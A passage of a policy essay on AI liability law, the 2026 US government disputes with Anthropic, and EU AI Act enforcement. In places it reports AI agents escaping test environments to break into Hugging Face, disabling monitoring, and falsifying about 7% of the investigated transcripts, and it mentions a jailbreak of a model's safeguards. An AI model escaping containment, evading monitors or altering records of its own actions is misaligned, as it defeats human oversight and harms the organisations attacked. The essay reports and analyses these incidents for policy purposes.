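The developer holds nearly all the evidence, but courts can get around this to some extent. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compares an AI accident to a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. This works when any competent developer would have prevented the accident, but less well when the dispute is over how much monitoring was enough.

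Even having the evidence, it can be difficult to establish what happened. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand transcripts, each so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, so a lawyer who wants to show what a particular agent did may be relying on a record that the agent altered.

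The investigators also worked at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, and its own investigation was out of scope. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. A lawsuit has the advantage of not needing the company's invitation, but the court still needs the company to comply. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

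### Teachout's argument

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the fullest case for relying on ordinary law in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Her argument is roughly as follows.

1. AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption, the preemption of state laws and a regulator that deals only with AI.
2. Each request would move them out of a body of law that already protects people from dangerous products, and into a new one that is easier for them to control.
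3. Ordinary law deters because investors avoid products that could bring ruinous lawsuits. If a company hides such a risk when it sells shares, the SEC can stop the sale, and if it discloses the risk, investors will stay away.
4. Many different people can enforce ordinary law, including state attorneys general and anyone who has been hurt, so an industry that captures one federal agency hasn't escaped.

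She concludes that the country should strengthen these laws and add safety rules, rather than trade the old laws for new ones. She blames Section 230 for leading technology investors to expect such a trade.

Events since September support Teachout's last premise. California sued OpenAI after no federal agency acted on the Hugging Face break-in, and 15 states had already jointly demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Her second premise is weaker, because an AI agency releases companies from ordinary law only if it replaces that law. Dario Amodei's November outline would leave lawsuits and stricter state laws in place, so on that point his position is closer to Teachout's than her title suggests.

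The premise about investors is the least consistent with the facts. OpenAI and Anthropic have talked about catastrophe for years, and Anthropic reportedly does so in its prospectus, yet investors have evidently not stayed away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to those two companies.

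They may be behaving rationally. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a developer that has a 90% chance of being worth $50 billion and a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Shareholders don't have to pay a bankrupt company's debts, so the most they can lose is their $10 billion. They get back $45 billion on average, so the investment is worthwhile for them even though the expected damage to everyone else is $100 billion.

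### Where liability runs out

Teachout's best examples are cars and medicines, which lawsuits did make safer. Those products hurt people in many separate accidents, each small compared with the manufacturer's assets, and the suits accumulated until manufacturers changed the design or the label. Liability should work about as well for AI agents that corrupt a customer's files or leak its data. It deters much less when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, so the company may not buy safeguards against such harm.

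As a partial remedy, Gabriel Weil, another law professor, has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe, so that a company would pay for the larger risk while it still had money. The Hugging Face break-in might be such a case, but legislatures or courts would have to loosen the usual rules, which reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness.

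Public nuisance suits can take many years. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead paint in California homes, using the same public nuisance theory as Bonta, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A developer may replace its models dozens of times in nineteen years. A judge could issue an early injunction much sooner, but would have to write it before a trial had established the facts.

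Several parties can share the blame for one harm. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The shooter is plainly more to blame than the software company. Suppose a criminal with no money uses an AI agent to do $10 million of damage to a hospital, and a jury puts 50% of the blame on the criminal, 30% on the business that ran the agent and 20% on its developer. If each defendant owes only its own share, the hospital recovers only $5 million. If one defendant can owe the full sum, the developer might have to pay $10 million despite bearing only 20% of the blame, which gives developers a fair reason to complain.

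Negligence law requires damage, so nobody can bring a negligence claim over an escape that was caught in time, which probably describes many of OpenAI's 80 incidents. A state's power to sue without proving a loss is most useful in these cases, because near misses are the best warning of something worse. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also leave nobody to bring a claim or hear it. Liability can influence that risk only in advance, by making companies more careful about smaller accidents with the same causes.

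### Proposals to limit developers' liability

While Teachout and others want more liability, several legislators have proposed less.

| Proposal | What developers would gain | Conditions | Supporters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, Congress, June 2025 | Immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI | Publish documentation of the model and its design; no recklessness | Senator Cynthia Lummis | Not passed |
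| SB 813, California, 2025 | As first written, a defence against claims for injury or property damage | Certification by an approved private body | State Senator Jerry McNerney; Fathom | Stalled in the Senate |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Immunity for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Publish safety and transparency reports; no intent or recklessness | OpenAI | Apparently not passed |
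| White House framework, March 2026 | No state penalties when other people misuse a model | None stated | Trump administration | Not enacted |

The Illinois bill, which Anthropic opposed, is the oddest because a developer would face less liability for a larger disaster. If a developer's carelessness did $900 million of damage, its victims could sue for negligence as usual, but at $1.1 billion they would have to prove recklessness. The publishing condition adds little, since large developers already have to publish safety frameworks in California.

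Some legislators instead want to expand developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would class AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court, according to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*. Congress has not passed it either.

### The case for a conditional shield

Some protection from liability might still make the public safer if companies had to earn it. Part of the argument is about who makes policy. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents who blamed ChatGPT for their son's suicide asked the court to order age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* observes that such an order would amount to public policy. The court would be writing rules for hundreds of millions of users after hearing about one terrible case, while a certifying body could consider all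 of those users.

Liability also penalises developers for disclosing problems. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures against the company, including research on how hard capable models are to supervise and a report that agents had disabled monitoring. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the developer should study these problems less, or at least record less about them.

The best argument for limiting AI developers' liability concerns very large accidents. If a company can't pay for a catastrophe, the right to sue it for the full damage is of little use to victims, and they might be better off trading part of that right for something more useful. Congress made this trade for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry owes after an accident but requires the owner of every large reactor to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared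 fund if any reactor has an accident. Together, the insurance and the fund would now supply about $16 billion. A similar law could require AI developers to carry insurance, admit inspectors and pay into a fund, and in return limit their liability beyond what the insurance and fund would cover.

None of the four proposals in the table would do this. They would take away the right to sue and in return require mostly documents or certificates, and Responsible Care's audits showed how easily a company can have good paperwork and bad results. A legislature that can set conditions for a shield can usually impose the same duties without one. It can also protect candour more narrowly, by keeping safety reports out of evidence while leaving the company liable for the harm. Juries can treat a certificate as evidence of care without having to accept it as proof, roughly as American courts already treat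 compliance with most safety regulations.

The exchange on the nuclear model seems worth making if the cap on liability applies only above a sum that developers could not have paid anyway. A lower cap would mostly protect companies that could have afforded to be careful.

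## Government control without a statute: Anthropic's disputes with Washington in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice took drastic action against Anthropic, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The Pentagon tried to cut the company off from many of its customers after a disagreement over contract terms, and the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models for nineteen days. Critics of self-regulation usually assume that if companies don't set the limits on AI, a legislature will. In both these cases executive agencies acted instead, which was certainly national control but is much harder to describe as democratic law.

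### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

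Anthropic argued that Claude was too unreliable to use in weapons, where a mistake could be so grave. It also argued that AI makes things possible in surveillance that existing law was never written to address. A developer is well placed to judge the reliability of its own product. The surveillance argument, however, is partly about what the law ought to forbid, and Dario Amodei has no more authority on that than anyone else. But a supplier doesn't need authority to decline a sale, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

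The government argued that elected leaders and the people they appoint decide how the country fights, within the laws that Congress passes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the point more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to one that supplies essential military AI while reserving control over lawful uses. The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, an arrangement that would be poorly suited to war.

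This is the argument from consent that critics of the industry make, used here against a company that wanted more caution than the state did. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon should stop other people from buying Anthropic's.

### Punishing the supplier

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

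Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

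### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One of the statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the other designation and the president's order before a trial judge in California.

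The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms does not pose that risk. The government's only explanation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon regulations assign that job to a different official, and Michael was still negotiating the contract at the time. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government stopped relying on the claim.

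Lin also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban contractors from dealing with the company. The government's conduct also suggested little fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and by April officials were discussing how the government might use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

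On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He also held that a supplier's motive is irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the statute she applied was narrower.

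Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing terms the government disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. This ability is ordinary in commercial software, but the majority's reading could make it grounds for designation.

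The courts also differed over free speech. Lin relied on the memo's criticism of Anthropic for acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and on the timing of the punishment, a day after Amodei's public refusal. The appeals court thought the contract dispute was the cause, since the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for years while the company campaigned about AI safety. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the punishment came on 27 February, which was also Hegseth's deadline. The memo's wording is stronger evidence. Perhaps the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude because of the refusal, but wanted so many others to stop too because of the publicity.

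On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December. For now, one designation is void and the other is in force, so contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but civilian agencies can still buy it.

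### The order of 12 June

The second dispute began with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. It asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, under details to be written by a group led by the National Security Agency. The order was meant to be voluntary and expressly created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president couldn't have created one without a statute authorizing it, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried.

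Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing export restrictions on Mythos and Fable 5. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* gives the fullest account. Mythos was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic had given it only to selected partners. Fable 5 was a publicly available version with extra safeguards. Amazon researchers had apparently found a narrow "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards, that made Fable 5 provide information about weaknesses in websites. Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity firm, said such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

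The letter barred Anthropic from making the models available to foreign nationals, including, in theory, its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off access for everyone to be sure it complied.

It is not publicly clear which provision Lutnick invoked. The Commerce Department's main power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, and the department can restrict a single company by letter without first publishing a rule. That would explain how an export control could stop Americans in the United States from using a product. Access returned on 1 July, but it is also unclear why the order ended. The department may have accepted a fix to the safeguards or decided that it had overreacted.

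Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic than with the model. That suspicion is reasonable given the history. But OpenAI, which had no such feud, soon received similar but milder treatment, so the administration's worry about hacking was probably at least partly sincere.

### Permission without a licence

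On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It added that such vetting should not become the norm, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The restricted release lasted two weeks.

The administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in early August. The White House then said it would keep the document secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. A developer outside the process may not know whether the framework covers its next model.

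In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner notes that it is still unknown which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether a participating developer can still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. People with quite different politics agree that the framework amounts to licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary "in name only", and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same view by late June.

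A licence normally involves an application and a decision, but here an official makes a request that the developer can legally refuse. The developer agrees because it has seen what happened to Fable 5, it may want government contracts, and fighting could delay the release longer than agreeing would. Just Security is probably right that a court would strike down a compulsory permit system with no basis in statute, but a developer that has consented to a request has very little to challenge in court.

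This gives officials a lot of leverage over a company whose revenue depends on the release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could use that leverage to extract concessions that might serve the public at first but later restrict speech. For example, a president could ask a developer to make its chatbot less critical of the president, and the public might never learn of the request.

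### Against the rule of law

Lawyers disagree about what the rule of law requires, but most would include published rules, reasons for decisions, equal treatment, a chance to appeal, and authority from a legislature.

| | Pentagon designation | Export order of 12 June | Early-access framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published rules** | Two statutes, neither written with contract terms in mind | General export rules, but no known threshold for AI models | Secret |
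| **Reasons** | A four-page memo, which Anthropic saw only after suing | A suspected jailbreak, with little public evidence | None published |
| **Equal treatment** | Applied to Anthropic alone | Applied to Anthropic alone | Impossible to check |
| **Appeal** | Yes, but only afterwards | Very limited | None known |
| **Authority from Congress** | Upheld under one statute, rejected under the other | Probably, under export law | None for a compulsory system |

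The Pentagon's designation was angrier than what came after it, but it does better on most of these tests. Its statutes required written findings, which gave judges something to examine and exposed a factual mistake about how Claude works. A short conversation with Anthropic could have corrected that mistake, and Lin thought this was why the company should have had a hearing first. The Washington majority considered the missing steps harmless because a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This standard is worrying because it gives people the least protection when the official deciding their case has already made up his mind.

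An appeal against the June order would have been much harder. The 2018 export act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the usual law on how courts review agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but a ruling may come too late to help. Anthropic waited seventeen days to win even a temporary order in its California suit, and the export restrictions ended after nineteen.

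It is not certain that the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI unequally. Anthropic lost a model that was already on sale, whereas OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, so officials could ask it to go slowly instead of ordering a withdrawal. The government could show that this difference explains its decisions by publishing the standard it applied to both companies.

### How much speed excuses

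The government's best reply is that it had no time to write a rule. That can take an agency months, and a model that helps people break into computers can do a lot of damage in a week. Judges have some sympathy with this argument. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it heard the case, and weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the military's needs "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

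Yet the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude. If it had really feared sabotage, it would have been strange to leave the software running through a war. The urgency of the June order is easier to justify, because Fable 5 was already public and officials couldn't know how far the jailbreak would spread.

Even there, urgency only justifies acting first and explaining later. In August 2022 the Commerce Department told the chipmaker Nvidia by letter to stop selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. About six weeks later the department published general rules with technical thresholds, so other companies could tell whether the restrictions applied to them. No similar rules appear to have followed the letter to Anthropic.

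The AI framework could state which hacking abilities trigger a review without revealing the tests. De Mooy, who accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, points out that export rules have long specified the strength of encryption they cover, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

### Self-regulation, a statute, or neither

Some conclude from episodes like these that the government should leave oversight of AI to the industry. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, favors standards that practitioners develop through experience, though it admits this would be slower and messier than licensing. Anthropic's conduct partly supports this view. The company restricted Mythos before any official told it to, and it refused two uses of Claude that many Americans would find alarming. But outsiders,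 not Anthropic, found the hole in Fable 5's safeguards, and a company acting alone can't prevent the uses it refuses. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

Self-regulation also seems to need the rule of law more than its defenders admit. A developer can keep a safety rule that the government dislikes only if the government can't ruin the company over it. After the September ruling, companies considering such a rule will know that a federal court has upheld excluding a developer from Pentagon work for having one.

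Having a statute is not enough to constrain officials. Hegseth had one to act under, and Lutnick very likely did too. Congress wrote both in broad terms and for other purposes, so officials could apply them to a dispute that nobody in Congress had debated. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry now miss Biden-style regulation. This is not very surprising, since a company can plan around a strict rule more easily than around an official's changing preferences.

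A law written for frontier models could keep an emergency power but limit it. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model would apply only to an imminent risk of catastrophe. On the public evidence, a jailbreak that mostly helps defenders would not have qualified. Congress could also require written reasons within a few days and a judge's approval for any extension. Amodei still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, which would give more power to an executive branch that has just used its existing powers against his company. The limits Anthropic suggested in June, such as making an agency go to court first, seem important for that reason.

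Resolving the Pentagon dispute would take a different law, one that binds the government as a user of AI. American policy on autonomous weapons rests largely on a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the department can rewrite it. If Congress decided by statute which weapons may fire without a person's approval, and how far agencies may use AI to watch Americans, those limits would no longer depend on the contract terms Hegseth could get a supplier to accept.

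## The European Union's AI Act and companies based abroad

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the kind of statute on frontier AI that Congress has not passed. It sets published duties for the most capable models. A company facing a fine gets a hearing first and can appeal to a court afterwards, which is more protection than Anthropic had in its disputes with the US government. Most of the developers the Act affects are American or Chinese, so it is also the main test of whether one jurisdiction can regulate frontier developers based in another.

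### How the Act reaches a company in California

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires most developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they release a model there. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. If it has reason to believe the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the regulator why.

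That regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, tell a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. The early argument that online conduct has no territory is weak here, because a sale to a hospital in Lyon happens in France. The EU can threaten to cut off a developer's access to about 450 million people without having to seize anything in San Francisco.

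A developer can avoid the Act by staying out of the EU market. The Act also doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, an exemption that has become important since the Hugging Face break-in.

### What developers must do, and by when

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. The developer must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the model's training material.

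Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Anthropic later proposed the same threshold to Congress, while California's is ten times as high. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally powerful.

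The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model from attackers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation among the dangers the Commission has in mind. Publishing a model's weights excuses a developer from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

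The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. Meta's maximum fine would be about $6 billion, roughly a quarter of what the New Mexico privacy judge ordered it to pay. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it misleading answers.

Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, and some of the dates that appear in older accounts are now wrong.

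| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on models already sold in the EU before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| "High-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
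| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

### The Code of Practice

Developers can't tell exactly what words like "adequate" and "state of the art" require. The Code of Practice, a form of co-regulation, is meant to supply the details. Independent experts, rather than companies, drafted it after consulting many interested groups, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). They published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. Developers had their own workshops with the drafters, and campaigners complained about this privileged access. Still, the companies had less control over the text than American oil companies had over the standards that their lobby group wrote.

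The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Under it, a company promises to write a safety framework, to have outside evaluators test its models in most cases, and to report incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company also promises to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it largely decides for itself which risks are acceptable. Letting companies set their own standard was the main weakness of the voluntary frameworks, and the Code only partly fixes it.

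A company that signs the Code can cite it as evidence that it is obeying the Act, while one that doesn't must show the Commission another adequate method of complying. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't exempt a company from the Act; the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes the codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one creates no legal presumption that a company has complied.

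Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular.

Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and complained that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty is weak, because a company without the Code knows even less about what will satisfy the regulator.

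His other complaint has some merit. The Act requires developers to test their models but doesn't clearly require them to hire outside testers, a requirement the Code adds. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the AI Office uses the Code to interpret the Act, Meta will have to follow much of the Code it refused to sign, even though no legislature will have voted on the details.

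### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training material nor joined informal talks with the office. Some of these companies may have only older models, which have until 2027 to comply. But publishing a summary is one of the Act's easier duties, and it had applied to new models for a year.

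The office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that both had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This limits any duty to report, because a developer can report only what it has noticed.

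Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not fined any developer under the Act.

#### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

Legal experts disagree about this, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The companies can point to the exemption for testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission can answer that developers of systemic-risk models must reduce risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale. A developer will struggle to use the exemption for testing a model it already sells in Europe, but at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal experiment,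 so the outcome may differ from model to model.

It is also unclear whether the break-in was a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Access to five datasets doesn't obviously qualify, unless the datasets held personal data, whose protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

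If the companies win these arguments, the Act will be weakest at the stage where some of the worst accidents could happen. American product liability law has much the same gap.

#### Who does the checking

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is fewer than the 45 or so FAA employees who supervised Boeing's in-house inspectors, though there are few frontier developers to supervise. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, which has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful of these, because the office otherwise depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it.

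### What the omnibus delayed and dropped

European companies lobbied against the Act as hard as American ones did. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. On 18 November France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules, and the next day the European Commission proposed changes to the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The European Parliament passed an amended version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

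The official reason for delaying those rules, that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready, was true. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission their contact point for enforcement by March 2026, though the deadline was the previous August. It is unreasonable to make a company meet a standard that nobody has written, but national governments were partly responsible for the lateness and then voted for a delay because of it.

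The delay also creates some lasting exemptions. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the rules apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, or if it is intended for public authorities, in which case the deadline is August 2030. Under the original timetable, a company that launched software for screening job applicants in November 2027 would have had to comply from the start. Now it could sell the same version for years without ever complying.

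Lawmakers also relaxed some other rules. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now need only take measures to support their understanding. AI in machinery now falls under a separate law on machines, and the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general legal force. But lawmakers added the ban on sexual images and widened the AI Office's authority over products that developers build on their own models.

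The omnibus left the duties on frontier models almost unchanged. It therefore helped manufacturers and sellers of hiring software much more than it helped OpenAI or Google.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government has used trade policy to push for weaker European digital rules. In November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in those rules. In December, the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. That month the State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed EU digital regulation, from the country.

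Most of this anger was about older laws. The Digital Services Act deals with illegal content on platforms, and the Digital Markets Act with the market power of the largest technology companies. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

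It is hard to show that any of this changed the AI Act. The Commission had published its omnibus proposal several days before Lutnick made his demand in Brussels, European companies wanted much the same changes, and the rules that matter most to American frontier developers survived. An effect on enforcement is more plausible, because a formal case against OpenAI could now reduce European steelmakers' exports, and the officials deciding whether to bring it will know that. The Commission's early requests also went to Chinese companies, which makes it harder to argue that the law singles out American companies.

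### Did the law cost Europe products or investment?

Several AI products reached Europe late. Google's chatbot Bard arrived about four months after its American launch in 2023, and Meta's AI assistant took about a year and a half. Apple held back its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023.

None of these cases is good evidence against the AI Act, because its duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Privacy law caused the problems with Bard, Meta's assistant and ChatGPT, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act. Companies may also have been worried about the coming AI Act, but they did not give that as their reason. The leading American developers have continued to sell models in Europe since the duties began.

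Europe is behind in AI investment. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, which has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. That 24-fold gap is much larger than the difference in the size of the two economies, so a country can fall far behind without such a law. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi found that EU funds raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States. He blamed a fragmented market and expensive energy as well as regulation.

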